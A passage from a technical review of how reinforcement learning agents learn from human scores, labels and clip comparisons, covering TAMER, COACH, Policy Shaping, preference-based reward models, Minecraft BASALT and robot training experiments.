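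After every step, participants moved a slider between −50 and 50. Its labels ranged from scolding and a mild electric shock to praise and treats, with "Do Nothing" at zero. The dog never learned anything, because the researchers had programmed all its movements. Over the first two episodes it was bad, alright or good, depending on the participant's group. In the third episode, every dog behaved like an alright dog. The researchers then compared the scores for the first step of that episode, which was identical in all three groups:

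| Behaviour in the first two episodes | Mean score | Median | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 | 22.2 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 | 24.6 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 | 20.7 |

People tended to reward the step if the dog had been bad and to punish it otherwise. Scores in the group with the bad dog differed from those in each of the other two groups (p < 0.01, after correcting for multiple comparisons). This contradicts the assumption that a person's score depends only on the state and the action.

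The evidence that the bad group's scores were above zero is weaker. The researchers' planned one-sided test gave p < 0.05, but its test statistic of 1.71 corresponds to a two-sided p of about 0.09. The alright and good groups did not differ significantly.

The averages also don't match the advantage very well. By that measure, a dog that was alright and stayed alright should score near zero, and a good dog that became alright should score lower. Instead, the dog that stayed alright got the lowest average score. People may have been punishing it for failing to improve after two rounds of training. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that scores depend on past behaviour than it is for COACH's formula. It also covers only one step of one simple task, and the paper's text does not give the number of participants. Since the researchers told people how good the dog was, the experiment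 doesn't show how well people can judge an agent's policy by watching it.

### When a smaller reward undoes a lesson

If people's scores shrink as an agent improves, TAMER can unlearn a correct action because someone praised it. MacGlashan and colleagues constructed such a case with a wheeled robot that had to stay still whenever it could see a ball and drive forward if it saw only a cylinder. To teach it to stay still, the trainer gave it a burst of rewards, which the software added together. The trainer then taught it to drive towards the cylinder. With both objects in view, the robot correctly stayed still, but when the trainer gave it one more reward for this, it drove forward.

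Some illustrative numbers show why. Suppose the robot sees both objects and predicts a score of 4 for staying and 3 for driving. The trainer presses the button once, which counts as 1. With α = 0.5, TAMER's new prediction for staying is

4 + 0.5 × (1 − 4) = 2.5

This is below 3, so the robot drives. Under COACH, any positive score makes the scored action more likely. If the robot stays with probability 0.70 and drives with probability 0.30, a score of +1 for staying raises its probability to about 0.76 with the same step size.

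The researchers designed this case to expose the weakness, and it depends on the first rewards being much larger than the last. Training repeatedly on stored rewards should reduce the problem, because the old ones would still count. COACH has the opposite weakness. If a trainer who used to give +4 gives +1 to show that an action is now only just acceptable, the action still becomes more likely.

### How untrained people use a reward button

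TAMER and COACH both treat a score as a judgement of something the agent has just done. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal tested this assumption with 18 people who taught a simulated robot called Sophie to bake a cake. Sophie used Q-learning, with the human scores as part of its reward. Participants could send a score between −1 and 1 at any time, and could click an object, such as a bowl, to make the score about that object. The instructions described the scores as feedback, and the algorithm did not use which object people had clicked. All but one participant successfully taught the task.

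Many of them used the button to give directions. Fifteen of the 18 people rewarded an empty bowl or baking tray that was still on the shelf and that Sophie had not yet used, apparently to suggest that Sophie pick it up next. For eight people, fewer than half of their object rewards concerned the last object Sophie had used. An algorithm that credits these rewards to the previous action reinforces the wrong action. If Sophie has just turned towards the shelf, praise for the tray raises the estimated value of turning but not of picking up the tray.

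People also praised more than they punished, with 69.8% of scores positive on average. Most participants already favoured praise in the first quarter of training, when Sophie was still performing badly. Some said they thought Sophie would learn better from praise. Others may have given up on punishment because it had no visible effect. *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (Cederborg, Grover and colleagues, 2015) reports that people used the scoring button less for encouragement when they had a separate button for it.

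Finally, people adjusted their feedback to the learner. Thomaz and colleagues expected them to give fewer scores over time, as earlier work had found, but the number of scores per action rose over the first three quarters of training. Participants said they gave more feedback once they noticed that it helped. Many also stopped using object rewards when these made no difference. As in the dog experiment, people responded to the learner's behaviour, but the rise in scores goes against the idea that praise always fades as the agent improves, so a designer can't rely on a single pattern of change.

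### Labels as evidence about the right action

Policy Shaping avoids some of these problems by ignoring the size of a score. It counts how often the person has called an action "right" or "wrong" in a given state, and assumes that each label is correct with probability C. If Δ is the number of "right" labels minus the number of "wrong" ones, the probability that the action is good is

C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

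With C = 0.7, one "right" label gives a probability of 0.70, two give 0.84, and two "wrong" labels give 0.16. An action with no labels, or with equal numbers of each, stays at 0.50.

The agent multiplies these probabilities by those from its own reinforcement learning, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose its own learning gives the early policy for state B, and the person has called pressing wrong twice and shifting right once:

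| Action | From the agent's own learning | From the labels | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press down | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| Shift sideways | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| Lift and try again | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.14 |

The labels are never added to the reward, so they can't accumulate over time and create a praise loop. A repeated "right" also never counts against an action, unlike the smaller reward in the TAMER example.

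The method depends on the value the agent assumes for C. Griffith and colleagues simulated a teacher who was right 80% of the time. When the agent assumed 55%, it learned hardly any faster than without a teacher. Assuming 100% sped up learning in their two games, but they warn that overconfidence can lead to a worse policy, particularly when feedback is rare. *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills* (2021) estimates C for each simulated trainer during learning. Once the agent has a good estimate, a trainer who is always wrong is as useful as one who is always right, because the agent can reverse the labels. Without a good estimate, the agent can draw the wrong conclusion from the labels. If a trainer is right only 20% of the time, two "wrong" labels mean that the action is good with probability 0.94, but an agent that assumes C = 0.8 calculates 0.06.

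The formula also treats every label as independent. A person who misunderstands a situation will probably misjudge it the same way each time. If that person labels a good action "wrong" ten times and C = 0.7, the formula gives the action a probability of about 0.0002, although the ten labels contain little more information than one.

Cederborg and colleagues tested the method with 26 human teachers, setting C to 0.7. The teachers all judged the same recorded games of *Pac-Man* on two boards, and agents then combined the labels with Q-learning over 1,000 games. Agents trained with the human labels averaged 462 and 413 on the two boards, compared with 426 and 354 for agents without a teacher. Labels from a simulated teacher that knew a winning strategy led to averages of only 444 and 372. The simulated teacher marked moves as wrong whenever they differed from its own strategy, even if they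 would also have won. People accepted several ways of winning, which made their labels more useful despite their mistakes.

On average, people gave no label for about 30% of actions, and the instructions they received affected how useful their labels were. When Cederborg and colleagues told half of them that *Pac-Man* would treat silence as approval, the scores fell to 447 and 371. The scores changed little, to 459 and 410, when the researchers told the other half that silence meant the move could have been better. Both groups had already judged mirror-image versions of the same games, so fatigue alone is unlikely to explain the drop.

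### Choosing between clips

People may find it easier to say which of two attempts is better than to score each one. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) plots live scores from 50 people in three games and finds no clear relation between behaviour and score for most of the people. Almost identical moments in the same recording often received very different scores. Some of this variation may come from delayed reactions or changing standards, but either would impair learning in an algorithm that treats scores as fixed labels.

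Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, use comparisons to train a reward model r̂. The agent practises with r̂ as its reward, the system shows a person pairs of clips from this practice, each 1 to 2 seconds long, and the choices are used to refine r̂ while the practice continues. The person can also call two clips equal, or say that they can't compare them, in which case the system discards the pair. The predicted probability that the person prefers clip 1 is

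P(1 preferred) = exp(Σr̂₁) / (exp(Σr̂₁) + exp(Σr̂₂))

where Σr̂₁ and Σr̂₂ are the total predicted rewards of the two clips. This is the noisy-choice formula from earlier with two options and β = 1. If the totals are 1.2 and 0.2, the model gives a 73% chance that the person picks the first clip. Training minimises the log loss, which is 0.31 if they do and 1.31 if they don't. A surprising choice therefore changes the reward model more than an expected one.

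People sometimes press the wrong button even when the difference is obvious. Christiano and colleagues allow for this by assuming that 10% of choices are random, which keeps every prediction between 5% and 95%. One mistake can then add at most about 3 to the loss. Without this assumption, a mistake on two clips whose predicted total rewards differ by 10 would add about 10, and training to reduce that loss might distort the model's rewards.

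"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" also compared scores and comparisons with a computer in place of the person. The computer supplied either the exact total reward of each clip or only which clip in each pair was better. On simulated robots, comparisons worked much better, because the sizes of the rewards varied widely and were hard to predict. On Atari games, neither was consistently better. Comparisons can therefore make learning easier even when the scores contain no human error.

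The formula assumes that people prefer the clip with more reward, but they may be judging the quality of the decisions. For example, two one-step clips might both start in state B. In one, the arm shifts the card into line, and in the other, it presses and tilts the card. With the simple reward for a seated card, both clips earn 0, so the formula predicts that people will be evenly split, although almost anyone would prefer the shift.

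*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) proposes that people compare *regret*, or how far each action falls short of the best one available. If shifting is worth 0.80 and pressing 0.20, their regrets are 0 and 0.60. Putting the negative regrets into the same formula gives a 65% chance that the person prefers shifting. The regret model predicted real people's choices better than the total-reward model did. The paper also proves that the regret model identifies the best policies given unlimited data from people who choose by regret, while the total-reward model can fail to identify them even if people choose by total reward.

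*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens if people judge by regret but the designer assumes they judge by total reward. The reward model then learns something close to negative regret, which is 0 for the best action and below 0 for every other. An agent that maximises the sum of these numbers will still choose the best actions, so the mistake may seem harmless.

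A constant added to every step's reward can do more harm in a task that can end. Comparisons between equally long clips can't determine this constant, because it raises both totals equally. If the fitted model happens to add 0.1 per step, the best action earns 0.1 instead of 0 each time, and an arm can again do better by never finishing. Christiano and colleagues made their predicted rewards average zero and hid the endings of episodes from the agent. They hid the endings so that they wouldn't reveal the goal, but this also removes the incentive to avoid finishing.

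### Matching a live score to an action

Live scores always arrive late, usually by about 0.2 to 0.8 seconds, according to MacGlashan and colleagues. An agent that acts once every two seconds will normally receive the score before its next action, but one that acts 20 times a second will take another 4 to 16 actions before the score arrives.

COACH credits a score to the action taken a fixed number of steps earlier. It also gives some credit to older actions through an *eligibility trace*, a running record in which each action's share of the credit shrinks with every step. If steps last 33 milliseconds and the share shrinks by 5% per step, it halves in about 0.45 seconds. A trainer can also choose a slower trace that shrinks by 0.01% per step. Halving then takes almost four minutes, so a single reward can reinforce a long sequence of actions.

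TAMER treats the delay as uncertain instead. It gives each recent action a weight equal to the probability that the person was responding to it. The version for neural networks, which Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017), in *Deep TAMER*, used to train agents for the Atari game *Bowling*, minimises

w × [Ĥ(s, a) − h]²

for every action with a weight w above zero. It assumes that the delay is equally likely to be anything from 0.2 to 4 seconds. At 20 steps a second, this window of 3.8 seconds covers about 76 actions, and each has a weight of 0.05/3.8, or about 0.013.

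Each action in the window is given the full score. If one bad action earns −1, the predictions for all 76 actions move slightly towards −1, even though the other 75 may have been harmless. The network learns to distinguish them only over many scores, because the bad action tends to be in the window when the person is displeased, while most of the others also appear in windows that end in praise. If a harmless action nearly always comes just before the bad one, the network will keep predicting too low a score for it.

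Warnell and colleagues observed about one score every 25 steps, so a typical action falls within the windows of about three scores. A narrower window, covering delays of 0.2 to 0.8 seconds, would assign credit more precisely because it would include only 12 actions, each with a weight of about 0.083. But the algorithm would miss the right action whenever the person took longer than that to decide. Neither window helps with the directions that Sophie's teachers gave in advance, because both assume that a score comes after the action it refers to.

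### What a score leaves out

Scores do not name a better action. If a person gives −1 for pressing in state B, COACH has to share out the probability that pressing loses. With α = 1 and a policy that adjusts a separate preference for each action, the early policy changes like this:

| Action | Before the score | After the score |
|---|---|---|
| Press down | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| Shift sideways | 0.30 | 0.44 |
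| Lift and try again | 0.10 | 0.12 |

Shifting gains most of the probability because the arm was already more likely to shift than to lift. If lifting had been more likely, it would have gained the most from the same score. With three actions, a few more attempts will show which one is right, but an arm that can move by any amount in any direction has too many possible actions to try one by one.

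A trainer can also score only what the agent has tried. Li, Gomez and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Interactive Reinforcement Agent Planning with Human Demonstration*, describe the problem this causes for a TAMER agent that plans several steps ahead. The trainer can't score the states near the goal until the agent reaches them, but the agent may need those scores to get there. They used one demonstration to give the agent an initial reward model, which substantially reduced the feedback it needed to learn the best route through a small grid. One of the researchers did all the training, so the reduction could be different for other trainers.

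Comparisons have the same gap. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the start of training, the reward model was trained only on clumsy early behaviour. In *Pong*, some agents then learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and repeated the same rally endlessly. Collecting comparisons throughout training lets people correct such behaviour after it appears.

Finally, scores reflect only what the person could see. The standard rewards for the simulated robots in the same study included a penalty for large motor forces, which Christiano and colleagues removed because people can't see those forces in a video. They also suspect that short clips of the game *Q\*bert* confused people, which may be why an agent trained on human comparisons failed to complete the first level. With the memory card, the gripper may hide a slight tilt, and a person who thinks the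 card is fully in will praise a failed insertion. If they also believe that the card needs a hard push, they will praise hard pushes, and the agent will learn to press too hard even if it predicts the scores accurately.

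## Human assessment in games

Games are convenient for testing assessment because most of them keep a score. Researchers can hide the score from the agent, train it on a person's judgements alone, and then use the score to measure how well it plays. They can also have a computer read the score and judge the agent in the person's place. This simulated judge never gets tired or makes mistakes, so the results show how well an algorithm can do with ideal feedback but are little guide to how it would do with real trainers.

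### A fast start in Tetris

In *Tetris*, the player stacks falling pieces and clears a line by filling a row. Knox and Stone used the game to test TAMER, in which the agent chooses the action it predicts the human will score highest. Each action was the final placement of a piece. The agent acted less than once a second, so a trainer could judge each placement before the next. The agent predicted scores with a weighted sum of features describing how a placement changed the board.

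Knox and Stone had nine people train agents by pressing one key for praise and another for criticism. At least a quarter of the trainers could not program, and the researchers told them nothing about how the agent learned. They told trainers without a computer science background to expect about 10 minutes of practice and 15 minutes for the experiment. Each person practised on two agents, and the published results come from the third.

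By the third game, the agents cleared an average of 65.89 lines. Knox and Stone (2008), in *TAMER*, had already reported more than 50 lines by that point. For the other methods, the 2009 comparison relies mainly on figures that other researchers had published:

| Method | Lines cleared in game 3 | Lines cleared at its best | Games needed to reach its best |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER, with human trainers | 65.89 | 65.89 | 3 |
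| Relational reinforcement learning | 5 | 50 | 120 |
| Policy iteration | about 0 | 3,183 | 1,500 |
| Cross-entropy search | about 0 | 348,895 | 5,000 |
| Genetic algorithm | about 0 | 586,103 | 3,000 |

TAMER was far ahead of every other method after three games, but the genetic algorithm eventually cleared almost 9,000 times as many lines as TAMER did. Most trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they thought they couldn't make the agent any better. A TAMER agent stops changing without new feedback, while an automatic method can keep improving as long as it keeps playing. The experiment doesn't show whether the trainers' judgement or the agent's simple scoring model limited TAMER's performance.

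Human training had a smaller advantage in a task that was easier for ordinary reinforcement learning. Nineteen people trained the simulated hill-climbing car described earlier, which acted about every 150 milliseconds, too fast for a trainer to score each action. On average, the TAMER agents did better than a well-tuned temporal-difference learner for the first five episodes and about as well after that. The five best trainers' agents stayed ahead for all 20 episodes, while the five worst trainers' agents did somewhat worse than the temporal-difference learner. The four trainers without a computer science background did at least as well as the other fifteen.

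### Fifteen minutes of Bowling

The *Tetris* agent used features that a programmer had chosen. Warnell and colleagues wanted people to train an agent whose only input was the screen, and tested their neural-network version, Deep TAMER, on the Atari game *Bowling*. The player moves a character up or down, releases the ball, and can make it curve once on its way to the pins. Reinforcement learning programs of the time did badly at this game, with several scoring only 35 to 70 points after days of training.

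Nine people each played two games to provide a baseline score, then practised giving feedback for 10 minutes, during which they could ask the experimenter questions. The experimenter then reset the agent, and each person trained it for 15 minutes. A session typically produced about 1,000 feedback signals. The program kept them all in a replay buffer and learned from a batch of them every ten steps.

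The agents' average score passed the trainers' own average after 7 minutes, and passed the score of a professional game tester from an earlier study by the end of the session. Six of the nine agents played better than the person who had trained them, which supports the idea that people can judge play that is better than their own. Two standard reinforcement learning programs learned nothing useful in the same 15 minutes. Five people also trained agents with the original TAMER, using the same images and procedure, and those agents also failed to learn. Warnell and colleagues think the original TAMER's weighted sum was too simple to predict scores from raw pixels.

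Several features of the experiment made success easier:

- It covered only one game, with four actions: up, down, bowl and do nothing. Each frame starts with the same ten pins, so an agent that has found one good roll can use it again.
- Before any person was involved, the researchers trained an image encoder on screens from random play. It compressed two screen images, or 51,200 pixels, into 100 numbers. The part of the network that learned from people then had only about 2,000 adjustable values, compared with 76,035 in the encoder.
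- The 15 minutes leave out the practice session, so each trainer actually spent 25 minutes giving feedback.
- The trainers' own scores came from just two games each. Beating them is a low bar, although beating the professional tester is a higher one.

The newer agent differed from the original TAMER in several ways, including its encoder and deeper network, so the comparison does not show which change mattered most.

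Reinforcement learning without human feedback has since become very good at *Bowling*. *Agent57* (2020) lists average scores of 251 for the program Agent57 and 260 for another program, MuZero, compared with 161 for an average human and 23 for random play. These programs needed a great deal of practice. According to *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022), Agent57 scored only 34 after a billion frames, while a newer program, MEME, reached 262 in 200 million frames, or about 39 days of play at the Atari's normal speed of 60 frames a second. It is unclear how close 262 is to a perfect score, because Warnell and colleagues give the maximum as 270, but *Learnable Behavior Control* (2023) lists a human record of 300.

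An agent no longer needs a human trainer to play *Bowling* well. The trainer's main advantage is speed, since 15 minutes of training at about 20 steps a second is only 18,000 steps.

### Comparing clips from Atari games and simulated robots

Deep TAMER needs a person to watch in real time, which is impractical if an agent needs weeks of practice. With the reward model of Christiano and colleagues, the agent can practise while nobody is watching. In their Atari experiments, people compared 5,500 pairs of 25-step clips, so they saw at most 275,000 steps, about half a percent of the 50 million that each agent took.

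The experiments covered seven Atari games and eight simulated robot tasks, such as making a four-legged body run. Each robot task used 700 human comparisons. Most judges were contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm, but one of the researchers gave the feedback for two robot tasks. A comparison usually took 3 to 5 seconds, so each task required between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time. The researchers covered the score on the Atari screens so that the agent could not read it.

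They compared these agents with two other groups. One learned from the true reward by ordinary reinforcement learning, and the other learned from a simulated judge that always preferred the clip with more true reward.

On the robot tasks, 700 comparisons were enough to nearly match learning from the true reward. With 1,400 simulated comparisons, the agents did slightly better than with the true reward, perhaps because the reward model also assigned reward to behaviour that usually led to reward later. Human comparisons ranged from half as useful as simulated ones to equally useful, depending on the task. The exception was the four-legged robot, which learned considerably more from human comparisons. The contractors had been told to prefer clips in which it stood upright, and this helped more than the true reward's bonus for staying upright.

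The Atari games were harder, even with a simulated judge:

| Game | Result with simulated comparisons, relative to learning from the true score |
|---|---|
| *BeamRider*, *Pong* | Equal or close, with only 3,300 comparisons |
| *Seaquest*, *Q\*bert* | Close in the end, but slower |
| *Space Invaders*, *Breakout* | Clear improvement, but never equal |
| *Enduro* | Hard to learn with either |

The simulated judge made no mistakes, so human error can't explain the shortfall in *Space Invaders* and *Breakout*. With enough comparisons, agents scored 50 points in *Breakout* instead of about 20.

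On most games, agents trained on human comparisons did about as well as those trained on simulated ones, or slightly worse. Results from 5,500 human comparisons were often similar to those from about 3,300 simulated ones, which is 40% fewer. Christiano and colleagues suggest this may be because people made mistakes, contractors working on the same agent disagreed, and they worked at uneven rates. If many judgements arrive at once, they all describe the agent at one stage of its training, and later behaviour gets too few.

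The worst result for human feedback was the failure in *Q\*bert* described earlier. In *Enduro*, a racing game, an agent trained on human feedback did better than the standard algorithm trained on the true score, though only about as well as DQN, another well-known algorithm. The true score rewards overtaking, which an agent rarely manages by driving at random. People also preferred clips in which the car was catching up, and this gave the agent something to learn from before it could overtake.

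These results show how well people can convey a goal that somebody has already written down. The contractors played each Atari game for five minutes before giving feedback, and their instructions listed what counted as good and bad play, such as shooting enemy ships and not getting shot. There is also less evidence from people than from the simulated judge, because each human result comes from a single training run, while the simulated results are averages of three or five. The endless *Pong* rallies described earlier came from agents trained with a simulated judge.

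Christiano and colleagues also taught three behaviours for which no reward existed. A one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. A two-legged robot learned to move forward on one leg from 800 comparisons, and a car in *Enduro* learned to stay level with other cars from about 1,300. But the researchers gave all the feedback themselves and judged the results from videos, so these examples are weaker evidence of what untrained people could teach.

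### Minecraft tasks with no score

Two competitions called MineRL BASALT tested agents on tasks in *Minecraft* that have no score. Players of the game explore and build in a world made of blocks. The agents had to find a cave, make a beautiful waterfall, build a pen with animals in it, and build a house that suited its village. It would be very hard to write a formula for a beautiful waterfall or a suitable house.

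The organisers gave competitors recordings of people doing the tasks and let them use any method. They then showed human judges pairs of videos and asked which agent had done the task better. TrueSkill, a rating system for game players, turned these choices into a score for each agent on each task. The scores depend on the other agents in the competition, so scores from different years cannot be compared.

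The table gives average scores from *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022) and *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023).

| Year | Entry | Average score | Main source of its behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | KAIROS (1st) | 0.67 | Hand-written rules, an image classifier and cloned navigation |
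| 2021 | obsidian (2nd) | 0.61 | Demonstrations |
| 2021 | NotYourRL (3rd) | 0.55 | Demonstrations |
| 2021 | Organisers' baseline | −0.21 | Behaviour cloning |
| 2022 | GoUp (1st) | 0.73 | Hand-written rules, image detectors and cloned movement |
| 2022 | UniTeam (2nd) | 0.13 | Actions copied from similar moments in demonstrations |
| 2022 | voggite (3rd) | 0.06 | Behaviour cloning with hand-written adjustments |
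| 2022 | Organisers' baseline | −0.32 | Behaviour cloning |
| 2022 | KAIROS | −0.36 | Demonstrations and human comparisons |
| 2022 | KABasalt | −0.38 | Demonstrations and a reward model based on comparisons |
| 2022 | Two expert human players | 2.17 and 2.43 | |

None of the six leading agents learned from human judgements of its own behaviour. The 2021 winner, described by Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues (2022) in *Combining Learning from Human Feedback and Knowledge Engineering to Solve Hierarchical Tasks*, did use human labels. People labelled 81,888 images from human demonstrations with what the images showed, such as a cave or open ground. They did not rate how well anyone had acted. A hand-written program used a classifier trained on these labels to decide what the agent should do next.

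Goecks and colleagues asked seven people to compare their winning agent with three alternatives, and collected 268 judgements. For overall performance, human players were rated 32.6, the winning agent 25.5, a version with hand-written navigation 24.2, and plain behaviour cloning 20.3. The ratings had standard deviations of 1.4 to 1.9, so the gap between the winning agent and the hand-written version could be due to chance. Most of the improvement over cloning seems to have come from the hand-written parts.

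The third-placed team in 2021 planned to use comparisons and based its design on *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), which combines comparisons with demonstrations. The team ran out of time to collect human judgements, so a program labelled the clips using three rules: human play was better than the agent's, the agent's was better than random play, and later clips were better than earlier ones. The reward model predicted these labels with more than 80% accuracy, but training on it did not visibly improve the agent, so the team left it out. This result is more informative about the simulated judge than about human assessment, because the rules captured very little of what makes a good waterfall or house.

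The 2022 competition is a more direct test, because two teams, KAIROS and KABasalt, built comparisons into their methods. Neither scored higher than the cloning baseline, although the differences were small. Limited time may be part of the reason. The rules allowed four days of computing and 10 hours of human feedback for all four tasks, or about one day of computing and two and a half hours of feedback per task. Christiano and colleagues used the same model of graphics card for about a day on each Atari game, with about five hours of comparisons. The *Minecraft* teams had about half the human time for much harder tasks, one of which could last 14,400 steps. KABasalt also struggled to get its reinforcement learning software to work with the large pretrained model that the organisers had supplied.

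Human assessment was more useful for ranking the agents than for training them. In 2022, the organisers collected 3,049 valid judgements from 65 online workers, after removing 417 of low quality. The workers had to show basic knowledge of *Minecraft* and explain each choice. They called 28% of the cave comparisons a draw, and 44% of the animal pen comparisons. In 2021 the figure was 80%, although the organisers used different judges that year. The rankings clearly separated expert players from every agent, but Shah and colleagues warn that a second round of judging might have changed the order of the top three in 2021.

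### Larger groups of untrained trainers

Most studies of live feedback have involved fewer than ten trainers, often including the researchers themselves. For *GUIDE*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024) recruited 50 adults with no experience of the tasks or the algorithms. Each person guided agents in three games: a simplified version of *Bowling*; *Find Treasure*, in which the agent searched a maze it could only partly see; and *Hide-and-Seek*, in which it chased a computer-controlled opponent through a maze.

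GUIDE replaces the usual buttons with a window in which the trainer moves the mouse to show how well the agent is doing at each moment. The program adds this rating to the game's own reward:

total reward = human rating + game reward

It assumes a fixed reaction delay of two seconds in *Bowling* and one second in the other games. While the person gives feedback, a second network learns to predict their ratings. After 10 minutes the person stops, and this network supplies the ratings for the remaining 10 minutes of training.

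In the two maze games, GUIDE had a success rate up to 30% higher than the same reinforcement learning algorithm without human ratings, and reached the same level in half the time. Averaged over all 50 trainers, it also beat an updated version of Deep TAMER by up to 40 percentage points, partly because GUIDE used the game reward and Deep TAMER did not. The comparison with ordinary reinforcement learning is fairer because both agents received the game reward.

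All the methods performed similarly in *Bowling*, with GUIDE only slightly ahead. Warnell and colleagues found their large advantage in the original game, which is very different from GUIDE's version. In GUIDE's version, the agent chooses the starting position and the curve of the ball in one action, then receives a reward for the pins it knocks down. A game consists of ten such decisions, each with an immediate result, so human feedback can add little. In the original, the agent must choose a long series of small movements before it finds out whether they worked. The maze games also give the agent little guidance, with a penalty of 1 for every step and a reward of 10 only at the end.

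People seem to have helped the maze agents mainly by teaching them to explore. In *Find Treasure*, agents with human guidance uncovered the maze faster than the others during the first 10 minutes, but the difference later disappeared. This comparison used only the 15 trainers who scored highest on a set of cognitive tests, so it may overstate what a typical person would achieve.

*CREW* (2024), which describes the software platform that GUIDE used, includes instructions for participants in the same three games. The instructions state the goal of each game, such as reaching the treasure as quickly as possible. As in the Atari experiments, people were helping an agent towards a known goal, so the results do not show how well they could teach it a goal that only they understood.

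*Learning to Cooperate with Human Evaluative Feedback and Demonstrations* (Verma and Acar, 2022) reports a much smaller experiment in which the benefit also depended on the amount of feedback. A volunteer watched two agents that had to shoot at the same spaceship to destroy it, and pressed a button whenever they cooperated. Each press added 1 to the agents' reward. The agents earned more with some feedback than with none, and more again as the amount increased. The game ran slowly enough for the volunteer to keep up, and slowed further after each press to give them time to decide whether the agents were still cooperating.

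Live ratings as inconsistent as those in *Pref-GUIDE* may therefore still help on average if they are right more often than wrong, particularly when the game itself provides little guidance.

Some people were much better trainers than others. Zhang and colleagues gave participants six short tests, including tests of reaction time and the ability to rotate shapes mentally, and found that people with higher scores tended to train better agents. The tests of mental rotation and of fitting shapes together were the best predictors. The strength of the overall relationship is unknown because the paper gives a correlation of 7.522, and a correlation can't be greater than 1.

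## Human assessment in robotic control

Human assessment is harder to use with robots than with games. A robot may act dozens of times a second, it cannot practise faster than real time, and its mistakes can damage things. Researchers also usually have no hidden score for checking the trainer's judgments. The first researchers to train robots with live scores kept these problems manageable by choosing slow robots, simple movements or a simulated body.

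### Training with live scores

Many powered prosthetic arms respond to electrical signals from the wearer's muscles, and specialists often have to recalibrate the controller for each person. In *Online Human Training of a Myoelectric Prosthesis Controller via Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning*, Pilarski, Dawson and colleagues (2011) tested whether someone could tune such a controller just by approving or disapproving of its movements. They used a simulated arm and recorded muscle signals from one person with an intact arm, who reached, relaxed and retracted it on cue every ten seconds.

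The agent set the speed of the elbow and wrist after every 5 milliseconds of recorded signals. The user saw the target posture superimposed on the arm's actual posture and pressed keys to give scores of +0.5 or −0.5. An actor–critic algorithm treated these scores as ordinary reward, with γ = 0.99. Each run covered 300,000 steps, or 25 minutes of signals, and took less than 10 minutes of the user's time. The trained arm stayed on target most of the time, even with signals from a different day. An arm that learned for 750,000 steps from an automatic reward for having both joints within 0.1 radians of their targets did the same. The human-trained arm sometimes settled consistently to one side of a target, which Pilarski and colleagues attribute largely to what the user had accepted as close enough.

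At 5 milliseconds per step, a score that comes half a second late is 100 steps behind. But each target posture lasted about 2,000 steps, so a late score usually still applied to what the arm was doing. The researchers also made each reward fade over the following steps, because learning did not settle without this. If their printed formula is right, only 1% of the reward remained after one step, so the delay must have been tolerable mainly because the target posture changed slowly.

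In *Training a Robot via Human Feedback*, Knox, Stone and Breazeal (2013) used TAMER to train a physical wheeled robot called Nexi. Nexi could turn left, turn right, move forward or stay still. It chose between these actions using only the distance and direction of an object that the trainer could move around, both measured by a motion-capture system in the room. The trainer gave feedback of +1 or −1 with a presentation remote.

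| Behaviour | What Nexi had to do | Active training (minutes) | Whole session (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to | Approach the object and stop just before it | 27.3 | 38.5 |
| Keep conversational distance | Approach and stop about 2 feet away | 9.5 | 11.4 |
| Look away | Turn until it faced the opposite direction | 5.9 | 7.9 |
| Toy tantrum | Turn from side to side unless the object was near its front | 4.7 | 6.9 |
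| Magnetic control | Move as if the object repelled it from behind | 7.3 | 16.4 |

All five behaviours were trained with the same algorithm, and only the scores and the trainer's handling of the object changed. However, the first author did all the training, and the times cover only successful sessions. The trainer taught "go to" first, before gaining another half day of experience and finding a better strategy, so its longer time does not mean it was the hardest behaviour.

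Nearly all the failed sessions resulted from a mismatch between what the trainer saw and what the robot registered. When the object left the cameras' range, Nexi kept responding to the object's last known position, and the trainer unknowingly scored those responses as if they were reactions to its actual position. Knox and colleagues added an alarm that sounded whenever tracking failed. The delay between a new command and visible movement could also attach a score to the wrong action, so they made each turn last 2.5 seconds and all other actions 1.5 seconds, long enough for the trainer to see an action and respond to it.

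MacGlashan and colleagues tried a much faster robot. Their TurtleBot, a small wheeled base with a camera, chose one of five actions every 33 milliseconds: forward, backward, a turn in either direction, or nothing. The trainer used a game controller to give +1, +4 or −1. With COACH, which treats a score as a measure of improvement over the current policy, the robot learned five behaviours, each in less than two minutes including the time spent checking the result. Three were single skills: following a ball, keeping a set distance from it, and hiding from it. The other two combined skills:

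- In *alternate*, the robot had to travel back and forth between a ball and a cylinder. The trainer taught it to approach the ball and turn away when close, then taught the same for the cylinder, and finally put both objects in view.
- In *cylinder navigation*, the trainer first taught the robot to follow the ball, then used the ball to lead it to the cylinder. A single +4 at the end reinforced the whole approach, and the robot could then repeat it without the ball.

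TAMER learned the three single skills but neither of the combined ones. While learning about the cylinder, it lost part of what it had learned about the ball and drifted off course, an example of the unlearning described earlier. It also failed with the lure because it credits a score only to the last fraction of a second, so it could not reinforce the whole approach.

The comparison favours COACH in some respects, because the trainer, one of the paper's authors, deliberately reduced praise as the robot improved, a strategy that COACH supports and TAMER handles incorrectly. The researchers also built the image features by hand, filtering the camera image for the colours of the ball and the cylinder, so neither algorithm had to learn which parts of the image mattered. They report no success rates over repeated trials. The study shows that a fast robot can be trained quickly, but not how often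 an ordinary user would succeed.

### Reaction time, danger and practice

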